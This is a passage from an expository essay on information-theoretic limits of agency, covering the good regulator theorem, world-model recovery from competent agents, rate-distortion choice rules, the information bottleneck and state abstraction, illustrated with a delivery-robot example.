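The new theorem compares the agent with blind policies that pursue the same goal. A policy's score is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When only one outcome is acceptable, the score is $-\log_2$ of the probability of success, averaged over the kinds of weather, so certain success scores 0. The best blind policy takes the umbrella on half of all days, whatever the weather. It succeeds half the time in both rain and dry weather, so it scores 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, exactly the amount needed to know whether it is raining.

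A short argument proves the theorem for agents that hit their target exactly. It compares the agent with a twin that takes the umbrella just as often but ignores the weather. The twin's outcomes diverge from the agent's no more than its actions do, and the average divergence between their actions is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the weather. The twin's score is therefore at most that mutual information, and so is the best blind policy's, since it scores no worse than the twin.

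When the agent sometimes misses its target, the guaranteed minimum shrinks by a correction term, and the author argues that no proof can remove the correction entirely. The author also reports making significant use of two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the proofs, so the result for imperfect agents deserves some caution until others have checked it. The exact case is easy to verify by hand, and it is enough to show that the old theorem yields nothing about the umbrella because of the baseline it uses.

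The new version also covers agents that want to be unpredictable. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. The player is aiming for a mixture of actions, which an agent that minimised entropy would never aim for.

### Control over time

These results all concern a single action. An agent that has to keep something under control for hours needs information at a steady rate, because errors grow between observations.

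Suppose the robot knows its position on the road to within a strip 1 m wide, and any error doubles with each step. Without new information, the strip is 2 m wide after one step and more than a kilometre wide after ten. If the robot receives 1 bit after each step, identifying which half of the strip it is in, the width returns to 1 m each time, but even the smallest extra disturbance makes it grow. With 2 bits per step, the width halves each time.

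This is an instance of the data-rate theorem, by which a channel must carry information faster than the system generates uncertainty. For a system whose errors grow by a factor $g$ at each step, the rate $R$ in bits per step must satisfy

$$R > \log_2 g$$

If errors grow in several independent directions, the bit rates required for each add up. For example, if errors double each step in one direction and quadruple in another, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Directions in which errors shrink don't add to the required rate.

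In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd derived the lower limit for chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially, from an early form of their theorem. A blind controller cannot stop the uncertainty in such a system from growing, so any reduction has to come from measurement. In their later paper, they simulated a chaotic equation and controlled it only between steps 50 and 150. The controller measured the state and made small adjustments whenever the state came near a target point. The state stayed close to the target for those hundred steps, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

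Hagihara and Nair, in *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy*, prove a general form that also covers systems whose sensors measure only a function of the state. They define the slowest rate at which a system generates the information needed to bring its state back into a target region. Every controller must receive information at least this fast to do so, and any faster rate is enough for some controller.

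Their proof uses a controller that works in cycles. It starts each cycle with a fixed series of inputs, chosen so that the resulting observations reveal the full state. It then uses what it learned to steer back into the target region by the end of the cycle. The proof works only if such a series of inputs exists. The theorem therefore covers an agent that sees little at any one moment, as long as it can work out the whole state by waiting and testing. It doesn't cover an agent whose sensors never respond to something that matters. Hagihara and Nair also assume that the channel makes no errors and that the system isn't random.

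The required rate depends on how fast errors grow, not on how much the environment contains. A city may hold billions of changing details, but if errors in the robot's position double each second, just over 1 bit a second is enough to keep the robot on the road. This is partly why small agents can act successfully in big worlds. However, the limit doesn't specify how to find the right bit, and picking it out of a camera image may take a lot of computation.

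### The good regulator theorem

None of these limits requires the agent to have a model. The robot on the road needs to know which half of the strip it is in, but it might use that information only to follow a simple rule, such as "steer left if you are on the right". In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem whose title makes a much stronger claim: *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

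*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains the setting of the original theorem. A regulator sees the state $S$ of a system and picks a response $R$, and the outcome $Z$ depends only on $S$ and $R$. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and has no unnecessary complexity, which in practice means no unnecessary randomness. The theorem is that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

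The reason is that mixing two different distributions never gives less entropy than the lower-entropy one. If one heater setting reliably produces 20 degrees and another reliably produces 22, a regulator that tosses a coin between them adds a bit of avoidable uncertainty. If both settings produce the same temperature, tossing a coin does no harm, but the rule against unnecessary complexity excludes it.

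The title claims much more than this result supports. A regulator whose response is a fixed function of the state counts as a "model" even if the function is trivial. If the same response is best in every state, a good regulator always gives it, and nobody could learn anything about the system from the regulator. The theorem also assumes the regulator sees the whole state, which leaves out nearly every embedded agent. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so a regulator could satisfy it with a lookup table, a simulation of the system or a piece of bent metal.

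Entropy is also a problem as a measure of success here, as it was with the umbrella. A heating system that holds a room at exactly 60 degrees has very low outcome entropy, even if that is the wrong temperature. One reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem doesn't apply to it or to control systems in general. The post's author conceded that the theorem is probably useless for most practical control engineering, but defended entropy as one part of success. A thermostat that lets the temperature range evenly from −25 to 75 degrees averages 25, but one that keeps it in a narrow band around 25 is better. This is a reasonable defence of low entropy as part of the goal, but the thermostat still controls the temperature well without a model in any useful sense.

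### Wentworth's repair

In 2021, Wentworth repaired the theorem for regulators that see only part of the system. His regulator receives an observation $X$, which may not fully determine the system's state $S$. Instead of minimising entropy, it tries to maximise expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. Wentworth showed that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary randomness, depends on $X$ only through $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the system's states given the observation.

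For example, the robot might hear drilling ahead or see a queue of stationary cars. If both observations mean a 70% chance that the street is closed and don't differ in anything else that affects the delivery, the robot should respond to both the same way. It then behaves as if it had worked out the probability and discarded the observation behind it. This is closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the result is still about behaviour. A fixed response to everything still qualifies where one response is always best.

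Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same holds for regulators that minimise entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can treat each observation separately, because improving one response never makes another worse, but entropy depends on all the cases together. For example, a robot that always stops at the north gate when it hears drilling and at the south gate otherwise is predictable in each case, but its position is uncertain overall. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result for entropy-minimising regulators too, even when chance also affects the outcome.

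A more demanding version, also Wentworth's, comes closer to showing that an agent needs a model in its memory. In it, the regulator must store a summary of its observations before it learns which task it will face. Suppose one observation means that the usual street is closed with probability 10%, and another means 40%. If the robot only ever has to choose between this street and a much longer detour, it should take the street in both cases, so it can store the same thing for both observations. But if someone might later offer it a slightly longer route that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 25%, it has to store something different for each.

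With enough possible tasks, every difference in the probabilities affects the best action in at least one of them, so the summary has to preserve the whole distribution. The agent needs a model because it might face many different tasks. A thermostat can manage without a model because it has only one task. Researchers work out how small such a summary can be by merging situations that call for the same treatment.

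### Recovering a model from a general agent

Wentworth's regulator stores information about the state of its system. A robot that plans several steps ahead also needs to know how the city responds to its actions. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that anyone can recover this kind of knowledge from a sufficiently general agent's behaviour alone.

The theorem concerns an agent that acts to achieve the goals it is given. The agent is competent if, for every goal in a large set, its probability of success falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed fraction. A goal can be a sequence of simpler goals, such as reaching the bridge and then returning to the depot. According to the theorem, an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities are a world model because they are enough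 to predict the results of the agent's actions. The estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or can handle longer goals.

The method offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often turning left at a certain corner gets the robot to the bridge. The observer gives the robot a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: by reaching the bridge at most 60 times in a hundred left turns, or by reaching it more than 60 times. The robot's first action must show which one it is attempting. A competent robot picks the more likely one. The observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the probability of reaching the bridge is about 0.7.

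An observer recovers the model by asking the agent thousands of artificial questions, so the result doesn't show that the agent contains a separate component that it consults as a model. The knowledge could be spread throughout whatever produces the answers. The result also assumes that the agent can handle such questions, and an agent that delivers parcels perfectly but can't make sense of bets about bridges doesn't meet that assumption. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) criticises the set of goals as unnatural. Succeeding at bets about individual transitions is nearly the same as knowing the transition probabilities, so assuming that the agent succeeds at them already assumes much of the conclusion.

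Harwood and colleagues assume much less about the agent. Theirs has a single goal, which is to maximise reward over time, where the reward depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The environment has $n$ states and the agent has $m$ actions in each. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about how the environment responds, and then learns which policy is optimal in it, gains exactly

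$$I(\text{environment};\ \text{optimal policy}) = n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

The proof starts from the number of policies, which is $m^n$ because a policy assigns one of $m$ actions to each of $n$ states. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state swaps those actions in the optimal policy, so by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Apart from a negligible set of ties, each environment has one optimal policy. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original range, which provides $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

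For an environment with eight states and a robot with four commands, this comes to 16 bits. Fully describing how that environment responds would take 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 separate probabilities, because for each state and command, seven probabilities determine the eighth. So an agent that is perfect at one task may reveal very little about its world, and 16 bits is far less information than a world model in Richens's sense contains. The two results differ, again, because of the number of goals.

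The formula depends on what the observer assumes before seeing the policy. Harwood and colleagues treat all possible environments as equally likely, or at least assume that the names of the actions carry no information. An observer who already knew that "wait" never gets a parcel delivered would learn less from seeing an optimal policy avoid it. The formula also applies only to exactly optimal policies. Rate-distortion theory describes how much information an agent can save by accepting some error.

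### When the agent sees little

Richens's theorem and the 16-bit calculation both assume that the agent observes the exact state of its environment at every step. This assumption is false for an embedded agent, whose bounded size causes a further difficulty.

For the agent made of 10 switches in a world of 30, the other 20 switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. If each setting is a state and the agent has four actions, the formula of Harwood and colleagues gives 2,097,152 bits for the optimal policy, while the agent can store 10. In a typical environment of that size, drawn at random as they assume, the agent can't act optimally. An agent too small to hold the transition probabilities also can't be competent at every goal Richens's theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It might still do well at the few goals it pursues, especially in an orderly environment where the same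 action works in many states.

Harwood and colleagues point to later work that extends Richens's result to partially observed environments and to randomised policies. But partial observation limits what any such extension can recover. Suppose two cities would give a robot the same readings after every possible series of commands, but one has a tunnel under the river that the robot can neither enter nor detect. The same policy would then produce the same behaviour in both cities, so nobody could tell from the robot's choices whether the tunnel exists, however competent the robot is.

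## Compressing observations for a goal

A robot's camera usually delivers far more bits than its memory or planner can handle, even though the robot has too little information about some things, such as a tunnel it can't detect. It therefore has to compress what it sees by encoding it in fewer bits. How it should do this depends on its goal. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits needed for a goal and a rule for choosing actions based on them.

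### Compression with and without loss

Lossless compression lets the receiver recover the original exactly. It saves bits by giving shorter codes to more common messages. Suppose a dispatcher tells the robot by radio each morning which one of four routes is open, and the probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.75 bits on average, against 2 bits for a fixed-length code. That average equals the entropy, and Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits.

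Lossy compression can use fewer bits than lossless compression because it discards part of the original. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use the example of speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps every word, so it is enough for someone who only needs the words. It loses nearly all the information that would help identify the speaker.

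### The rate-distortion function

Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits needed to keep average error below a given level. Engineers usually apply it to copies, such as compressed photographs, and measure how far each copy is from the original. For an agent, the action takes the place of the copy. Let $d(x,a)$ be the utility the agent loses by taking action $a$ in state $x$ instead of the best action there. Then

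$$R(D) = \min_{\pi(a\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,A)] \,\leq\, D} I(X;A)$$

The minimum is over all policies, including random ones, whose average loss is at most $D$.

Defining error by the agent's goal determines which information the agent can discard. The colour of the customer's door never changes which action is best, so the policy that uses the fewest bits doesn't encode it. Two streets that lead to the door equally fast can also share a code.

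For a normally distributed quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ and error measured as squared distance, the function is $R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$. Each additional half bit halves the squared error, so the first bits remove the most error. The robot that corrected its position by half of each reading was exactly on this curve, because its half bit of information halved its squared error.

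### The information-priced choice rule

Instead of capping the error, one can charge the agent a price $\lambda$, in points of utility, for each bit of mutual information between the state and its action. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(X,A)] - \lambda\, I(X;A)$$

The same mathematics applies to a robot with a fixed capacity. $\lambda$ is then the rate at which a little more capacity would raise its utility, rather than a literal price.

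The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{q(a)\,2^{\,U(x,a)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $q(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, across all states, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from its usual mixture of actions and shifts it towards whatever pays best in the current state. Most papers write the exponential as $e^{\beta U}$, which is the same thing with $\beta = 0.693/\lambda$, so a large $\beta$ means cheap information.

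The derivation has two steps. In each state, the agent's action probabilities diverge by some amount from a set of overall frequencies $q$. Take the average of this divergence as the information cost, and hold $q$ fixed for now. Rearranging the objective for a single state $x$ gives

$$\lambda \log_2 Z(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy affects only the second term. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the agent does best by following $\pi^*$.

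For a fixed policy, the cost equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the agent's actual overall frequencies from $q$. The cost is therefore lowest when $q$ matches those frequencies, and that minimum is the mutual information.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The rule is circular as it stands, because the policy depends on the overall frequencies and the overall frequencies depend on the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two steps of the derivation:

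1. Start with any frequencies $q$ that give every action some chance.
2. In each state, multiply each action's frequency by $2^{U/\lambda}$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over the states, weighting each state by how likely it is. The result is the new $q$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $q$ stops changing.

Neither step can make the objective worse. Tishby and colleagues cite proofs that the process always converges to the optimum.

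Suppose the robot earns one point for taking the open route, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each bit costs half a point. The open route then gets a weight of 2<sup>2</sup> = 4, against 1 for each closed route. Starting from equal frequencies, the algorithm gives:

| Round | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 36% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
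| 2 | 45% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 53% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Limit | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

The robot never takes the two rarest routes, even when one of them is the only one open, because it would lose more points for the bits needed to recognise those cases than it would gain. It is right 60% of the time and uses 0.15 bits. If the penalty is at least one point per bit, the robot ignores the state and always takes route A, which is right half the time. Below about 0.43 points per bit, it uses all four routes.

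### What one bit can achieve

Now make the four routes equally likely. By symmetry, the robot takes all four equally often, so its chance of picking the open one is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{2^{1/\lambda}}{2^{1/\lambda} + 3}$$

| Price per bit (points) | Chance of a match | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.34 |
| 0.27 | 81% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.97 |

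With 1 bit of mutual information, the best random rule is right about 81% of the time, but a robot that gets one yes-or-no answer can be right at most half the time. For example, it might ask whether the open route is in the northern pair, then always take the first route in the pair that contains the open one. This rule also has exactly 1 bit of mutual information.

The pair rule wastes most of its one bit of information. When the second northern route is open, the robot still takes the first, so its action identifies the correct pair but earns nothing. A randomized rule can also be right half the time, using only 0.21 bits.

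The 81% rule responds differently to each of the four states, which is impossible with a two-valued message. It has only 1 bit of mutual information because it makes random errors, so seeing the robot's action still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the open route. A sensor with four possible readings that is wrong 19% of the time, with each wrong reading equally likely, has the same 1-bit capacity as an error-free yes-or-no sensor, and it would let the robot be right 81% of the time on a single delivery.

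With yes-or-no messages, the robot can approach 81% only if the dispatcher encodes many deliveries together. Suppose the dispatcher has 2 bits for two deliveries. If it sends one bit for each, the robot gets half of them right on average. If it instead uses both bits to name the open route for the first delivery and leaves the robot to guess the second, the average rises to 62.5%.

With 3 bits for three deliveries, the best code gets 70.8% right. At least two of the three open routes must be in the same pair, and the first bit identifies that pair. The other two bits select one of the patterns 111, 122, 212 or 221, where 1 and 2 are the routes within the pair. Whichever two deliveries have open routes in that pair, one of these patterns gives the correct route for both. Longer codes get closer to 81% but never exceed it.

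The dispatcher therefore has to know the third open route before the robot sets out on its first delivery. A dispatcher who instructs forty robots at once can encode all their routes together without waiting, but a lone robot at a street corner can't. Mutual information is an average over many cases, and Tishby and colleagues present it as a lower limit on the average number of bits per message.

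The same caution applies to memory. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) applies rate-distortion theory to how organisms perceive their environments and treats 2<sup>R</sup> as the effective number of internal representations. In the four-route example, 1 bit gives two effective representations, although the 81% rule distinguishes four states.

### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory requires someone to define the error first. Tishby and colleagues considered this its main problem, since nobody can write down the "correct" error function for something like speech. Their information bottleneck asks for a second variable $Y$ instead, such as the transcript, and counts as relevant whatever the signal reveals about it. The aim is a summary $T$ of the observation $X$ that minimises

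$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is the size of the summary and the second is what it preserves about $Y$. The solution has the same form as the choice rule:

$$p(t\mid x) \propto p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\,]\big)$$

A divergence replaces the lost utility. It follows from the objective, so nobody has to choose it, and it measures how much worse the summary predicts $Y$ than the observation does. The robot can merge drilling with a queue of cars without losing any information about closures, because the two make a closure equally likely, but merging an empty road with them would lose some.

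The algorithm gains a third step, which recalculates what each summary predicts about $Y$. It still converges but is no longer guaranteed to find the best answer, so different starting points can lead to different summaries. It also needs the full joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, and Tishby and colleagues left estimating this from samples to other work.

The bottleneck preserves predictive information even when that information doesn't increase utility. With a large enough $\beta$, it distinguishes a 10% risk of closure from a 40% risk even when the robot should take the same street in both cases. Like the summary in Wentworth's more demanding theorem, the extra detail suits an agent that doesn't yet know its task, but it wastes bits for an agent that does.

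*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the original choice of mutual information seems to rest on intuition rather than on a well-posed coding problem. Later work supplied such a problem by connecting the bottleneck to compression under logarithmic loss. In this setting, the receiver assigns a probability to each value of $Y$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value.

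### Paying to depart from a default

In Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, the cost is for deliberation. The agent begins with a default $p_0$, the probabilities with which it would act without thinking, and pays to change them. Its choice rule is

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

This is step 2 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm without step 3, so the default stays fixed. In the mutual-information version, the default is the agent's own overall frequencies.

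This matters when the default is poor. If the default in the unequal-routes example is fixed at a probability of one quarter for each route, with a penalty of half a point per bit, the robot picks the open route 57% of the time. It scores 0.40 points after the penalty, compared with 0.53 when the default adapts. Always taking route A is not a good fallback either, because it departs from the fixed default by 2 bits and so incurs a penalty of a full point.

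Ortega and Braun derive the logarithmic cost from three assumptions about the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to a narrower one. It depends only on the conditional probability $p$ of the narrower state, is the same whether the agent gets there in one step or several, and is higher for less probable states. Only a multiple of $-\log p$ satisfies all three.

The physical example is a single molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction $p$ of the box at constant temperature takes work proportional to $-\log p$. Turning a coin or a train to face a chosen way also fixes bits, but takes much more work per bit. The derivation therefore determines the logarithmic form, while the constant of proportionality depends on the machinery.

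### A consumer with limited capacity

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) applies the rule to a shopper. A shopper with unlimited capacity always buys the best affordable combination of goods, as in textbook economics, while one with no capacity follows habit.

The paper's main result concerns a standard law of demand, which says that a shopper doesn't buy more of a good when its price rises and they get enough extra money to compensate. Textbooks derive this law from rational choice. In Bhandari's model, the effect of a good's own price is a negative multiple of the variance in how much of it the shopper buys. A variance can't be negative, so the law holds whatever the shopper values, provided that the budget binds.

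Bhandari concludes that the law comes from the budget and the limited channel, not from rationality. But the proof assumes that choices follow the exponential rule, which is itself the solution to an optimisation problem, so it replaces one assumption about optimising with another. Economists also dispute whether mutual information is the right measure of the cost of attention, as Bhandari acknowledges.

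In the worked example, two goods cost 1 each and the shopper has 3 to spend. The average purchase is 1.25 of one good and 1.75 of the other at every capacity, and only the spread changes. At $\beta = 64$ the amount of the first good typically varies by 0.09, but at $\beta = 1/4$ it varies by 1.5, so the shopper would buy a negative amount about a fifth of the time. The budget also holds only on average. The example is best read as an illustration of the algebra. One proposition in the preprint incorrectly states that the information used falls as $\beta$ rises, when it actually increases.

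### Who finds the compression?

Finding the best compression can take more memory than it saves. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every state and the utility of every action in each state. For the 10-switch agent with four actions in a world of 30 switches, that means more than 4 million utilities. An agent that could store them all could also store the full optimal policy. The calculation could still be worthwhile for an agent with plenty of memory and a narrow channel.

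Ortega and Braun themselves note that a bounded agent would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent if it had to solve for the best use of its limits, and that deciding how to limit that calculation would be another problem of the same kind. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, quote the psychologists Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Pachur, who wrote that optimization "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added".

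That isn't true of every constraint. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions*, consider a map that a robot may simplify only by merging blocks of four neighbouring squares into larger squares. Under this restriction, an existing algorithm finds the best simplified map in a manageable time, but they assume that the probabilities are known.

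Doing without those probabilities makes the search harder. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* points out that assumptions about the distribution tend to be ad hoc, and uses a version of rate-distortion theory for single objects. That version replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, which no computer can calculate in general, and even approximating the curve requires a difficult search.

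Ortega and Braun reply that the agent shouldn't reason about its limits. It samples options at random until its resources run out, then takes the best one it has seen. An observer can describe its choices with a formula that the agent never calculated. Ortega and Braun prove that these choices approach the exponential rule as the number of samples grows, but the guarantee is informative only when that number is large, and random sampling and the exponential rule then both pick the best option nearly always.

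A different random search follows the rule exactly. At half a point per bit, the robot draws one of the four equally likely routes at random and checks it. The robot always takes an open route, but takes a blocked one only one time in four and otherwise draws again. It ends up on the open route 57% of the time, which matches the formula, after checking 2.3 routes on average.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated this kind of search with a million policies. The search effort depended on how demanding the agent was, and they note that adding policies doesn't change the effort if the proportion of good ones stays the same. But the agent still needs a default under which good policies come up often enough, and a sensible standard for accepting them.

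*The physical language of molecular codes* (Tlusty, 2010) treats organisms as competitors whose fitness depends on their molecular codes, such as the genetic code. Improving such a code is mathematically equivalent to designing a good communication channel. Evolution could carry out this search over many generations, so that each organism only has to run the resulting code.

Learning can do the same within one agent's lifetime. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) describes a system that divides a problem among several specialised decision-makers and gradually adjusts the division under limits on information. The gains must last long enough to make up for the time spent learning. If a robot spends 10,000 seconds learning a code that saves half a second per delivery, it recovers that time after 20,000 deliveries,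 provided the city doesn't change first.

Evolution has limits too. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good design is intractable under three leading theories of how minds economise, including the theory that minds make the best use of limited resources. By contrast, a classical maximiser is tractable to evolve but not to run. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* similarly concludes that adaptation would need astronomical resources to guarantee that simple rules of thumb are even minimally rational, and that adding several plausible assumptions doesn't remove the problem.

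These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but a particular lineage in a stable environment may still find a good code, and a code only needs to beat its rivals to spread. Evolution and slow learning can therefore explain how an agent acquires a useful compression that it could never have calculated, as long as the same problems recur. This doesn't show that the compression is the best possible, and a robot that has just arrived in an unfamiliar city has had no time to learn one.

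## Merging situations into abstract states

An agent that doesn't yet know its goals can still discard much of its past. If two histories lead to the same predictions about everything it will observe, the agent loses nothing by treating them as the same situation. This is a form of abstraction, which means treating different situations as one because the difference doesn't matter for a given purpose. Here the purpose is to predict as well as possible, and a narrower purpose lets the agent merge more histories.

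### Histories with the same future

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this rule in 1989 for sequences that no agent influences. Researchers call the resulting groups of histories causal states.

Suppose the delivery robot's city has a bridge that lifts for ships. The robot records a 1 for each minute the bridge is down and a 0 for each minute it is up. The digit after a 0 is always 1, while the digit after a 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

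There are 144 possible ten-minute records, but only the last digit affects what comes next, so these histories form just two causal states. The bridge is up a third of the time, so the entropy of the causal state is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.92 \ \text{bits}$$

A perfect predictor has to store this much, although the past and the future share far less information. The uncertainty about the next digit is also 0.92 bits if the past is unknown. Knowing the past reduces it to an average of 0.67 bits, since the uncertainty is 1 bit after a 1 and zero after a 0. The past therefore provides only 0.25 bits about the next digit, and once that digit is known, the earlier ones don't help predict what follows.

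The gap exists because the predictor's earlier state often can't be recovered from the future digits. If the next digit is 0, the bridge must have been down before. If it is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the bridge is equally likely to have been up or down, so one bit of what the predictor stored can't be recovered. Losing one bit two thirds of the time averages to the missing 0.67 bits. The predictor still needed that information because it had to predict the digit before it arrived.

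### Adding actions

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the same rule to agents that act. The paper is meant to help people who test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. Like the brain in a vat in the thought experiment, the agent has access to the world only through its actions and observations, so the simulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect those observations.

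Two histories $h$ and $h'$ now count as the same if they give the same predictions for every series of actions the agent might take next:

$$p(\text{observations} \mid h, \text{actions}) = p(\text{observations} \mid h', \text{actions})$$

A complete record of everything that has happened always works as a model. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget. Merging the histories in that record by the rule above gives a model called the ε-transducer, which they prove is the unique smallest model whose state contains nothing about the future beyond what the past reveals. Two agents that predict perfectly through the same sensors and actions end up with the same states once they merge those that make no difference to their predictions, even if they explain their observations in completely different ways.

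A simulation can be smaller than the best predictor. Suppose a street is either permanently open or permanently closed, with equal probability, and the robot checks it every morning. The simulation needs two states, and its designer can toss a coin at the start to choose between them. The robot needs a third state for the time before its first check, when it doesn't know whether the street is open.

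Merging can't reduce a three-state simulation, in which the street's condition stays undecided until the first check, to the two-state version. States can merge only if they give the same probabilities for the next observation, and these three states give probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 0 for seeing an open street. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that directly builds the smallest simulation.

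Designers can always reach a minimal size if they let hidden states have negative probabilities, as long as the probabilities of the agent's observations are correct. But nobody can draw a state at random if its probability is −0.1, so the simulation has no hidden events that testers could use to trace how an agent got into trouble. Rosas and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

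Exact merging can also leave the agent with more states than it can hold. Suppose the robot's sensor reports the wrong condition of the street one morning in ten. Its best prediction then depends on how many more "open" readings than "closed" readings it has had, and each value of this difference gives a different prediction. The street has only two possible conditions, but a perfect predictor would have to keep a count with no upper limit. When the difference reaches 3, the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of the more frequent reading, so a robot that only has to choose a route has little reason to count much further.

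### From all dynamics to the best action

An agent that knows its goal can merge histories that lead to different futures, as long as the difference doesn't affect the goal. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts several ways of doing this in order. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

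From finest to coarsest, the rules are:

| States merge if they share | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|
| The immediate reward of every action, and its probabilities of leading to each merged state | Details that never affect reward |
| The value of every action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | How the rewards come about |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | The results of acting badly later |
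| The best action and its value | The values of worse actions |
| The best action | How good that action is |

A coarser rule allows every merger that a finer one does, and usually more. All five rules let the agent represent the best policy, but an agent using the last one may be unable to learn that policy.

Suppose the robot starts at a depot and can turn left or right. Turning right earns 1 point and leads to a corner where going straight earns 2 more. Turning left earns no points but leads to a different corner where going straight earns 10. Going straight is the best action at both corners, so the coarsest rule merges them. With the corners merged, the robot can still follow the best policy, which is to turn left at the depot and go straight at the corner.

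Suppose the robot uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action's value. After each step, the robot moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus the best estimated value in the next state. Whatever value $v$ it learns for the merged corner, it will estimate that turning left is worth $v$ and turning right is worth $v + 1$. It will therefore settle on turning right and earn 3 points per trip instead of 10, and more experience will not correct the mistake.

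The second-coarsest rule avoids this because it keeps a corner worth 10 points separate from one worth 2. It might merge two corners where going straight is worth 10 points but turning back is worth 9 at one and 0 at the other. The robot would then learn a value for turning back between 0 and 9. That value is wrong for both corners but still below 10, so the robot goes straight.

An abstraction can also save time on a later task. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures this benefit as the expected time to find an optimal policy from scratch, divided by the expected time to find one using information transferred from an earlier task. But a robot that merged the two corners because the same action was best in both would have to separate them again if a later job required it to turn at one of them.

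### A simple agent in a complex environment

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) examine how well an agent can learn when it merges situations imperfectly and its environment is far more complex than it is. They divide the agent state into a summary of the current situation, knowledge gained from experience, and bookkeeping such as a clock. The designer chooses a rule that updates the summary after each action and observation. The agent then learns by a form of Q-learning, keeping one estimate for each combination of summary and action. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to the estimates for actions it has rarely tried.

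The key quantity is the distortion. For each summary $s$ and action $a$, take all the histories that produce that summary and compare the highest and lowest optimal value of the action. The distortion is the largest such gap:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\left(\sup_{h \to s} Q^*(h,a) - \inf_{h \to s} Q^*(h,a)\right)$$

In the depot example, the distortion is 8 points, because going straight is worth 10 points at one corner and 2 at the other. Dong and colleagues take the largest distortion over all sufficiently long planning horizons.

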